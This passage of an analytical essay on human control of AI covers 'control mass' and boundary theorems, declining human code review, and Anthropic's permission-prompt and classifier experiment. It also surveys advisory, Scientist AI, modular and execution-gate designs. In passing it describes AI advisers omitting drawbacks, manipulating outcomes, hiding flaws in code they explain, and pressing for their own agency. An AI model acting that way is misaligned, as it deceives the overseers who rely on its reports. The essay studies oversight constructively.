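with β and γ as positive constants, so that T approaches zero as decision-energy density grows. The proof sets traceability inversely proportional to the number of causal paths leading to an action, and assumes that this number grows with the density. Nearly everything the proposition asserts is already in those two assumptions.

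Responsibility can still be traced when a system acts very quickly. Knight Capital's router made millions of trades, yet the SEC could trace the loss to particular omissions by a technician and the firm. With good records, a very fast system's decisions can be easier to trace than those of a slow committee that keeps no minutes. The more convincing worry is that a person may be named as approving a decision they never really considered.

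An error rate that looks negligible in a test can be intolerable in a system that acts all day, because the risk of an irreversible loss grows with the number of actions. Shu and Wei call a decision irreversible if undoing it would have a large expected cost, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include using armed force, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing code that spreads by itself. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in 100,000, the chance is about 1 percent for a thousand actions and 63 percent for 100,000. For a million actions, such an event is almost certain.

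The chance of any loss depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Copies of one model may share a flaw, and in the extreme case either all 100,000 actions fail or none does. The chance of any loss is then only one in 100,000, but all 100,000 losses would happen at once. The average number of losses is one whether or not failures are independent. The formula also applies to people, and clerks who made such errors ten times as often would do worse over the same number of actions. It therefore supports reducing the number of irreversible actions, whether people or AI systems take them.

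### Control mass and its units

An adviser may influence many decisions without having the authority to make any. Shu and Wei therefore multiply decision-energy density by φ, the share of a decision-maker's decisions that may change things without being substantively reversed from outside, and call the result control mass. According to their fifth proposition, control has passed to an AI system when its control mass exceeds that of every human institution and it has some authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion. The proof only applies the definition, so the proposition can be no better than control mass is as a measure.

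Much depends on the unit of impact. Suppose a company has an investment committee that makes two decisions a month and an AI system that handles 10,000 customer refunds and complaints, and that each decision has a reach of one.

| | Committee | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 2 | 10,000 |
| Share that takes effect without reversal | 100% | 90% |
| Average impact in dollars | 500,000 | 50 |
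| Control mass in dollars | 1,000,000 | 450,000 |
| Average impact in customers affected | 1,000 | 1 |
| Control mass in customers affected | 2,000 | 9,000 |

The committee is in charge if control is measured in money, but the AI system is in charge if it is measured in customers. The result therefore depends on the unit, and Shu and Wei give no rule for choosing one. It also depends on what counts as one decision-maker. If the AI system runs as ten copies and each counts separately, each copy has a control mass of 900 customers, and the committee's control mass is again the largest.

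Multiplying averages causes a further error. Suppose an agent makes 99 decisions worth $10 each, which take effect immediately, and one worth $100,000, which a person can always stop. The decisions average about $1,010, and 99 percent of them take effect unchecked, so the formula gives a control mass of nearly $100,000, although the agent controls only $990. The result would be nearly the same if the company reviewed nothing. Adding up the impact of only those decisions that nobody can reverse would avoid this error, though the sum would still need a unit.

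### The three boundaries

Shu and Wei admit that their propositions need calibrating against real sectors. Their practical proposal, which sets three limits on what an AI system may do, depends less on measurement.

| Boundary | Rule | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible decisions | No such decision takes effect on an AI system's authority | The agent can propose deleting customer records but cannot delete them |
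| Critical resources | No AI system directly controls resources that greatly enlarge what it can do, such as compute clusters, energy controls or privileged credentials | A person holds the master password and the bank account |
| Self-expansion | An AI system's self-expansion authority grows no faster than a small rate ε, unless someone outside approves | The agent cannot give itself new roles |

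According to the paper's main result, the boundary stabilisation theorem, if these limits hold at all times, every AI system's control mass stays below that of the most powerful human institution. People could then keep control without proving that the AI system always behaves correctly, which would be valuable because nobody knows how to prove that for an open-ended system.

The final inequality does not follow, because the boundaries limit the AI system's authority in three areas but set no lower bound on human authority. Suppose the shop's agent makes a million reversible decisions a year about prices and stock, each worth $10, and nobody reverses any of them. The board makes one irreversible decision a year, worth $1 million. All three boundaries hold, but the agent's control mass is ten times the board's.

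The proof also does not establish a fixed ceiling on the AI system's self-expansion authority, because it limits only how fast that authority grows. If ε allows an increase of 1 percent of the starting level each month, the authority can double in 100 months and keep rising. The boundary also covers only growth that nobody outside the system approved, and customers routinely approve wider permissions.

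One way to repair the theorem is to count only irreversible decisions, which seems to be the intended meaning of the proof's last lines. The AI system's control mass is then zero under the first boundary, so any institution that makes one irreversible decision ranks above it. But the theorem then amounts to little more than the claim that people control the decisions the rules reserve for them.

The boundaries can still be good rules without the theorem. An agent with no right to delete customer records cannot delete them by mistake, regardless of anyone's control mass, and methods of enforcing such rules exist. But the theorem includes no minimum for real human decision-making. Shu and Wei themselves warn that a person who only ratifies the machine's decisions under time pressure has not kept control. If the board signs whatever the agent proposes, the agent makes the decisions even though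 the rule is formally followed.

### Does review weaken with use?

Shu and Wei expect institutions to hand authority to AI systems gradually. Institutions try to reduce the total cost of human review, AI work and delay, so they remove people first from routine tasks and then from less routine ones. A company lets the system carry out low-risk recommendations, then gives it more tools, then lets it handle exceptions and finally lets it obtain credentials as it needs them. Each step lowers the total cost, and no single step looks like a transfer of power.

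Their cost formula leaves out accidents, which give a firm a reason to keep reviewers. Suppose each action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, for an expected cost of $10, and each review costs $2. A reviewer who catches half of the bad actions saves an average of $5 per action, which justifies the expense. One who catches 14 percent saves only $1.40, so the finance department would be right to object. Review is therefore easiest to abolish once it has become a formality.

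The most detailed record of such a change comes from a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can examine before they join the main version, to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

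| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total tripled, the shares understate the rise in pull requests with no human review and obscure a rise in those with a commented human review. For every 100 pull requests in the early period, there were 310 in the later one. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a commented human review rose from about 39 to 65, so people were reviewing more than before, but not enough to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

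He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered and found none. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged into the main version, its author was no more likely to propose a repair to the same codebase than a new feature, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. These measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands any more. Reviewers may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so silence is an imperfect sign of a lax review.

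However, when the researchers compared code changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, took about 20 percent longer to pass it and attracted slightly more comments. Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI work more than other work. The company had too many changes of every kind to review, so it let changes bypass its reviewers. This fits Shu and Wei's prediction of declining human intervention quite well. It does not show a transfer of control in their stronger sense, because developers can usually undo a code change and the company could restore the old rules at any time.

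Open-source projects, where volunteers often review one another's code, show a different pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by a person together with AI are closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who don't own the code were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of what happens when people work without AI. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of the tasks people use it for, and some tasks, such as correcting spelling, need little scrutiny whoever does them.

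### Ninety-seven percent approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command that might have significant effects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because careful users would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent were bad. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, so they were evidently willing to refuse when a question seemed worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

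The company also ran an experiment that gives better evidence about the cause. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

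Formally, none of these commands could take effect without a person's consent, but in practice 86 percent could. This is the best evidence available that the control behind a boundary can disappear within one afternoon while the boundary itself stays in place. However, the testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own to lose, so they might have been more careful at their regular jobs.

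In August 2026, Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default for most individual and team customers. A classifier, itself an AI system, now decides whether a command may run. In the experiment, it stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so having a person review everything as well would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic was using its own data to justify a product change, and it had a commercial reason to favor the result because users of the automatic mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests. The company still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

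The change breaks Shu and Wei's first boundary whenever the agent proposes an irreversible command and another AI system approves it, because no person has authorised the command. Yet in this experiment the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. A company that insisted on human approval for each command would have respected the boundary but been less safe, at least until the agent and the classifier made the same misjudgment and something went wrong. Asking people fewer and larger questions may work better than either approach, and the 39 percent rejection rate for plans gives some support to that.

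Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study based on millions of interactions. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but they also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. They had moved from checking each step to watching the whole job. This can work well when the agent is changing a program that can be restored to yesterday's version, but if an action is irreversible, interrupting the agent afterward is too late.

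### Gradual disempowerment

Shu and Wei trace how authority passes to AI inside an organisation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when most organisations in a society replace people with AI, even if no AI system tries to take power. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions need people. Wages make up about 60 percent of US national output, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

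If AI systems did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to keep people content, and a strike would threaten nobody. People might not notice their loss of influence for a long time, because they could be getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while the share paid in wages fell from 60 to 12 percent, total wages would still double. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but command a smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

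Shu and Wei's boundaries would not prevent this, because officials could personally approve every irreversible decision in a state that no longer depended on its citizens for anything. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass the laws but rely on AI systems to suggest them, draft them and explain what existing law means. Voters would be sovereign only in name, and even an honest politician might be unable to tell what she was voting for.

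Governments can regulate companies, and voters can replace governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies also influence governments and voters. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes, and an industry that employed hardly anyone could do the same. A government might tax AI profits and share them out, but it would then depend on the AI companies for its income and need its citizens less. Competition also discourages strict human oversight, because a firm that insists on it may lose to one that doesn't.

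The historical evidence for this is mostly analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money and tend to be less answerable to their people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite earning a great deal from it, so institutions that are already strong may survive when they depend less on their people. How long they would survive a nearly complete loss of that dependence is unknown, since it has never happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If AI stopped short of replacing most workers, people would keep much of the bargaining power they lose in these scenarios.

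### Can institutions keep control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they can. Their best-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, and they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. They would disagree with Shu and Wei that friction has collapsed where the stakes are high. Running a command may take almost no effort, but a hospital or a court has to test an AI system, retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator before relying on it.

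They support this with a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complicated system, the company Epic's sepsis prediction tool, shows why institutions are cautious. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors were already treating.

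Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in July. His group measured how consistently agents perform, how well they handle small changes, whether they detect their own failures and whether those failures are recoverable. Over roughly two years, the accuracy of models from three leading developers rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings or run without people. If he is right, a firm that removes its reviewers too early will suffer for it, and competition will sometimes favour more careful firms.

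The software company fits this view poorly, because it moved most of its review to machines in months, not decades. Narayanan says that AI speeds up writing code but not the work of understanding it well enough to answer for it, and that this work may even grow. Total human review at the company did grow, as he would expect, but much more slowly than the code, and the company released the rest of the code without human review. He compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting. But a crane operator watches every load, and no person reviewed a third of this company's changes.

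Most of those changes probably mattered little, while Narayanan and Kapoor make their strongest claims about uses where errors are serious. Nobody has published a comparable record of human review in a hospital, a power company or a ministry over several years of heavy AI use. If review declined there as quickly as it did in software, the argument that adoption will be slow and careful would be much weaker, but if review stayed thorough, competition would look much less powerful than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

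The two computer scientists also argue that capability alone cannot overcome good controls. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Controlling a system without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard", they write. The July incident only partly supports this argument. OpenAI could still switch the agents off despite their skill, but a working off switch does not ensure that an organisation will use it in time.

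Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is partly a recommendation, since they describe AI as a technology that people can and should keep under control. They argue that new dangers call for new rules, just as the flash crash led to trading halts. The outcome therefore depends on governments and firms acting, often before a disaster has forced them to. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they favour making society more resilient over restricting what companies may release, but concede that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

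## Designs that keep reasoning apart from acting

Institutions hand decisions to AI systems partly because one system can analyse a problem, plan a response and carry it out. Some researchers therefore propose designs in which the component that makes a plan cannot carry it out. The designs differ in which function they remove or divide and in who makes the final choice.

Suppose the operator of a regional power grid must repair 60 worn lines and transformers before winter. Grid operators normally keep enough spare capacity for everyone to stay supplied if any one line fails, but a repair can use up that margin. A town with two supply lines depends on one of them while a crew works on the other. If the remaining line fails twice a year on average, it has about a 2.7 percent chance of failing during a five-day repair.

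An integrated agent could read the sensors, predict failures, draw up a schedule, order parts, book crews and switch off lines. If a crew were late, it would change the schedule and carry on. The operator can refuse to grant these permissions at the start, but after that people can only interrupt the agent. An engineer who objects to leaving the town without a backup must notice the plan before the agent switches off the line.

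### Systems that only advise

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Branwen (2016) quotes his definition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* before arguing against the idea. Under this definition, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then executes that action, while the tool shows it to the user along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought that almost all software keeps the calculation separate from the step that displays or executes the result, so programmers can choose the tool version. Bostrom (2014) discussed a similar design called an oracle, which only answers questions.

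Both designs let the system reason and plan but not act, so it has no direct way to acquire resources. The grid's engineer receives a schedule and can reject any part of it.

She may not know what to reject. Branwen warns that a tool's summary may leave out a serious drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible, and that people check less as they come to trust the tool. A tool told to minimise costs could recommend the five-day repair without mentioning the missing backup. Bostrom also worried that an oracle might change the world to make the questions it is asked easier to answer. The grid's adviser, if rewarded in training for accurate forecasts, might recommend closing the wind farms because their output is hard to predict.

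A comment in the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggests that a proper tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents it, so it would not select the wording for its effect on the reader. But the commenter concedes that the more specific this definition becomes, the less likely it is that nearly all powerful systems will meet it.

A system without the means to act may still plan toward a goal internally. Carlsmith points out that planning may help in answering a hard question, for example in choosing which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. It is an open question whether such planning would turn into planning about the users.

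### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train AI systems in a way that prevents hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Code around it, called the Scaffold, determines how the estimates are used. The Scaffold includes a Guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much harm an answer or action would cause and can block it. The design keeps reasoning in the Predictor and puts goals, plans and actions outside it.

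Ordinary language models learn by predicting what people wrote, and Branwen notes that this already enabled GPT-3, an early one, to imitate agents. Scientist AI's training data would instead record who said what. If a manufacturer claimed that its transformers last 40 years, the data would record that the manufacturer said so, and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the claim was true. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects once people use it. The Predictor could forecast that a warning will make the operator buy more transformers, but training would not reward it for causing the purchase.

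The Guardrail follows an explicit rule. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer or action, and p₀ the probability if it does not. The Guardrail blocks the release when

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the harm is a blackout in the town this week, with a probability of 0.1 percent if both lines stay on and 2.8 percent if the operator switches one off. The difference is about 3.4, so a threshold of 1 blocks the repair. With a temporary line that keeps the risk at 0.2 percent, the difference is 0.7 and the repair can go ahead.

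The rule assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that other cases need a separate analysis. Grid maintenance is one such case, because a Guardrail that counts only this week's risk would keep postponing the repair until the worn line failed in January. Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 100 steps raises the left side of the formula by 0.05, every step passes, but if the increases add up, the odds of harm rise 148-fold, raising a 0.01 percent risk to 1.5 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a limit on total risk, which the rule for single steps does not guarantee.

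Who makes the final choice depends on how people configure the system. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, have people set the goals, the limits, the unacceptable harms and the list of decisions that need human approval. In their example, the Scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and software compares these estimates with the thresholds. If the result is acceptable and the action is not on the list, no person needs to review it. The grid's engineer could refuse any outage or only the riskiest ones, depending on how the operator wrote the list.

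Honest forecasting can still leave a choice between forecasts that would each come true if published. Suppose a public warning of a blackout would lead people to charge their cars early and overload the grid. The warning would then come true, but so would a forecast of no blackout, so accuracy cannot determine which one to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) places this problem in the Scaffold, where Bengio and colleagues would resolve it using written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

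### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper concerns the Predictor alone. Training could by accident produce one that underestimates harm in just the pattern a disaster requires. One of their examples of such a disaster is a system that reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. They sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar training scores. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a group. At every stage of training,

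probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is sound, but the result follows almost directly from the definition of C. The formal condition requires only that C be finite, and if C is as large as 1/R, the bound is 1. The researchers acknowledge that neither R nor C is directly computable in practice, and they offer arguments but no measurements for why both should be small.

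They illustrate R with a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. But a single blind spot, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all the errors, and the share might then be closer to one in 100.

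The theorem also does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or interactions between Predictors. The most important omission here is the safety of Scaffolds that act as agents, which the researchers leave to future work. The component that plans the grid's outages could therefore still be unsafe, even with a perfectly disinterested Predictor.

### How far Scientist AI has got

According to Waters's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), Bengio launched the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design, with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. In January he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the theorem in July, refers to a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI.

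The case for Scientist AI rests on theory so far. The paper specifies what the conversion of raw text into attributed statements must achieve, but it provides no finished method and lists testing the conversion among the next tasks. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero's *Research* page describes the system as still being built, and the experiment presented there tests existing language models.

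### Many systems with separate jobs

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed spreading capability across many AI systems. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, each system does a bounded job, such as forecasting demand or designing a component, and stops once it has delivered the result. Developing new services is one of these jobs, so the collection can improve without a single agent in charge. People decide which services to use and for what purpose.

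Drexler's later open agency model describes how such systems could handle a large task together. Some propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose one. Other systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan within set budgets, while still others monitor the results. The design keeps every function but assigns each to a different part of the whole.

| Step in the grid's maintenance | Integrated agent | Divided design |
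|---|---|---|
| Set the goal, budget and permissions | The operator can refuse | The operator can refuse |
| Forecast failures and propose schedules | The agent continues without a decision by anyone | Separate systems submit several schedules, and engineers can send them all back |
| Assess the risks and choose a schedule | The agent continues without a decision by anyone | Other systems report the risks, and the chief engineer can reject every schedule |
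| Buy parts and book crews | The agent continues without a decision by anyone | The finance department can refuse to raise the budget |
| Switch off a line | People can interrupt if they notice in time | The control room can refuse on the day |
| Change the schedule after a delay | People can interrupt if they notice in time | The chief engineer must choose again |

The last row matters most because the decision loop closes there. If the operator lets the planners issue revised schedules directly to the crews, the chief engineer controls only the first version.

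The Open Agency Architecture, proposed by the mathematician David Dalrymple, adds a stricter test before execution. People and AI systems first build an explicit mathematical model of the part of the world that the plan would affect, and people state which outcomes they will accept. AI systems then look for a plan and a proof that, in the model, the plan stays within those limits. People make the main choices when they approve the model and the limits, so they do not have to judge every detail of the plan.

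A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model it uses. A power grid is a fairly favourable case, because electricity obeys known laws and engineers already simulate its flow. But the model might omit the possibility that a crew disconnects the wrong cable. Dalrymple's proposal still needs evidence that people can write adequate models of much less orderly domains. Drexler's depends on the separate systems staying separate and working well enough to compete with a single agent.

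### Programs that people can read

Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, would keep AI out of the running system. In the design he calls mediated control (Rivelli, 2025, *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*), an advanced AI writes programs with fixed rules, experts test them, and people decide whether to deploy them. For decisions that affect society, he would give the choice to elected bodies or even a referendum. A deployed program controls the system on ordinary computers, so the AI plans only in the sense of devising methods.

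For the grid, the AI might write a program that uses the condition of each line to produce a schedule under rules such as "never leave a town on one line for more than a day". Engineers can test the program on last year's data first and refuse to install it if they find problems. Once installed, it applies the same rules every day until somebody replaces it. Such programs can act fast without an AI making choices. Protective relays, which disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, already work in a similar way.

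These programs are easier to oversee because people can read their rules and the rules don't change by themselves. Rivelli emphasizes that the programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, while language models usually pick their words partly at random. That difference is less important than he suggests. Developers can turn off the random choice in a language model and still be unable to predict what it will do, and Knight Capital's router was faulty even though it ran fixed code.

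He recognises part of this problem. Some simple programs behave in ways that nobody can foresee without running them, so he asks for continuous monitoring as well as tests and, for the most critical parts, mathematical proofs. He also wants the AI to divide its code into small modules and explain each one. If the experts still can't understand the code, they may ask the AI for help. Relying on the AI's help weakens the protection, because an AI that hid a flaw in the code could also leave it out of the explanation.

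Rivelli accepts that his framework cannot guarantee safety against a determined deceiver, and he describes it as a thought experiment or a very general guideline. He argues that an AI that only writes programs has fewer ways to gain control than one that runs the grid. This is reasonable, as long as people examine the programs.

### When the parts form an agent

All four families are open to the objection that separate parts can together form an agent. Carlsmith illustrates this with an automated chief executive made of modules. One module predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for other systems. None of these modules needs to aim to raise earnings, but together they pursue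 that aim with plans based on a broad picture of the world.

The company in this example builds an agent on purpose. Grid engineers could likewise turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent by changing its last instruction from displaying the best action to executing it. Separating the choice of an action from its execution makes such a tool possible, but also makes this change easy. Carlsmith adds that modules may combine into an agent in ways nobody designed.

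The designers do not really deny this. Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents around the Predictor, and want the agency to be in code that people can audit. Lu and Bengio say that a system and all its safeguards may together count as the AI system that needs checking at the next level, so an assessment has to cover the combination as well as the modules. Drexler, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated" in his work.

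Dividing a system into modules can still help after the modules together have become an agent. The chief executive's plan passes between modules in a form that people can read, and people can replace the module that judges legality without retraining the others. Carlsmith notes that people could also do some of the sub-tasks themselves, including oversight, as a check on the rest. But he adds that a person whose work does not meaningfully constrain the system might as well be another module. He also expects pressure to remove people as they increasingly slow the system down.

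In mediated control, the corresponding danger is automatic updating. If the grid's program sends its results to the AI, and the AI's new version of the program goes live without anyone deciding to deploy it, the fixed program becomes part of an adaptive loop. Reviewing the program once then does not help, because the AI can replace it the next day.

### The pull from adviser to agent

Even if engineers keep reasoning separate from acting, their employer may want to connect the two, because the steps left to people limit the speed of the whole system, as they do in automated research. Branwen infers that a trading firm gains a large advantage by removing people from its decisions. He expects users to choose agents whenever they compete, unless the agents are considerably worse.

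Skipping human review saves a much smaller share of the time in grid maintenance. If software draws up the schedule in an hour, engineers review it for three days, and parts and crews take another 60 days, skipping the review shortens the job by less than 5 percent. The incentive to automate is weaker when physical work takes most of the time, so reasoning and acting are easier to keep separate in maintenance planning than in trading or programming, where acting can be as fast as thinking.

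Removing human review can improve an AI's decisions as well as speed them up. Branwen describes how chess players who worked with computers first used them to check for blunders, then mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. It is hard to defend human review on safety grounds if it makes results worse. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a grid engineer may reject a schedule for a reason that nobody included in the program's goal.

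Branwen's more original argument is that agents will also be better at thinking, because they can choose what to learn. Suppose the operator can make 100 inspections across two groups of transformers, and wear varies nine times as much in one group as in the other. With 50 inspections per group, the estimated sum of the two group averages has a variance (a measure of its error) of 1.64 in suitable units. If the adviser can assign 90 inspections to the more variable group and 10 to the other, the variance falls to 1.00, a reduction of 39 percent. This supports Branwen's point, but choosing what to inspect is a much narrower power than switching off lines, and an engineer could approve the list of inspections first.

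Branwen also claims that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer. This holds for ideal systems with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It does not show that the agent a company can actually build will stop when it should, and it leaves out the harm from mistakes that only an agent can make.

A tool may even recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, an AI that looks for the most efficient plan will count itself among the resources its owner can use. The AI that advises the grid operator might correctly calculate that the operator needs fewer standby crews if the AI can switch lines by itself. The operator can refuse, but must then pay for the extra crews.

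Developers feel a similar pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that laboratories are making AI systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It also argues that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven, whatever the engineers intend. Scientist AI is partly an attempt to avoid that kind of training. The post *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that good advisers could speed up later agents by giving them excellent planning from the start. It considers whether developers should therefore build agents sooner, though that would mean accepting a definite danger now to reduce a speculative one later.

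### The price of separation

Rivelli replies to the economic objection by limiting his claim. He admits that fixed programs may be too rigid for problems such as climate policy, that the necessary calculations may take too long, and that people may then turn to neural networks. He would reserve mediated control for systems where reliability matters most. Elsewhere he would allow combinations, such as a fixed program that runs the grid while an AI detects anomalies and adjusts a few settings within narrow bounds. After a storm that brings down 30 lines, the fixed program might have no suitable rule, and the operator would need people who still know how to schedule repairs.

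Neither he nor Bengio and colleagues measure how much their designs reduce performance. The closest evidence is the higher output of Claude Code users in automatic mode. It is weak evidence about separation because both groups used an agent, and the heaviest users may have preferred automatic mode anyway.

Carlsmith gives a reason to think that separating reasoning from acting could reduce performance less than it seems. People have often assumed that a machine will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks such predictions have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with much less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected. But he still considers planning with a broad picture of the world useful enough that companies will have strong reasons to automate it. For maintenance, a grid operator could test this in simulation by having the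 same AI model schedule last winter's repairs twice, once as an integrated agent and once in a divided design, and comparing the costs, the blackouts and the number of bad schedules that engineers caught.

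## Independent approval between a decision and its execution

When engineers separate planning from acting, they need an execution gate, an independent component or person that must approve a proposed action before it takes effect. On the power grid, the control room serves as this gate. The engineer on duty can refuse to switch off a line even if the outage is on the approved schedule. An agent that manages computers can make requests faster than people could read them, so researchers have proposed software gates, based on principles that are mostly decades old.

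### Least privilege, constant checks and two keys

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight principles for controlling what each user of a shared computer may do. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list to five principles Saltzer drew in 1974 from his work on Multics, an early multi-user system.

Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task requires. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline's reservation agents can change a passenger's booking if they can supply the passenger's name, but only the boarding agent can print the whole passenger list, so a careless reservation agent can't give it away. A related principle is to refuse everything that nobody has explicitly allowed. If someone forgets an entry in a list of permissions, legitimate work stops and people notice,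 whereas a gap in a list of bans may go unnoticed for years.

Complete mediation means checking every access, including those during start-up, repairs and shutdown. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the user's authority may have changed since. Similarly, if an agent has permission to restart a server at two o'clock, that permission should no longer be valid at five, when an online sale has begun.

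Their principle of two keys, now better known as separation of duties, is that no single party can complete a sensitive action alone. They cite bank safe-deposit boxes, and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. How much a second key helps depends on its holder's judgement. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, 86 percent of the testers let a dangerous command through. Two such testers, judging independently, would still both let it through about three-quarters of the time.

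*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) finds that least privilege and separation of privilege became staples of security practice, while complete mediation "failed to thrive". Complete mediation probably lagged because checking everything takes time and requires engineers to find every route by which a program can act. The recent proposals for AI agents are largely attempts to revive it.

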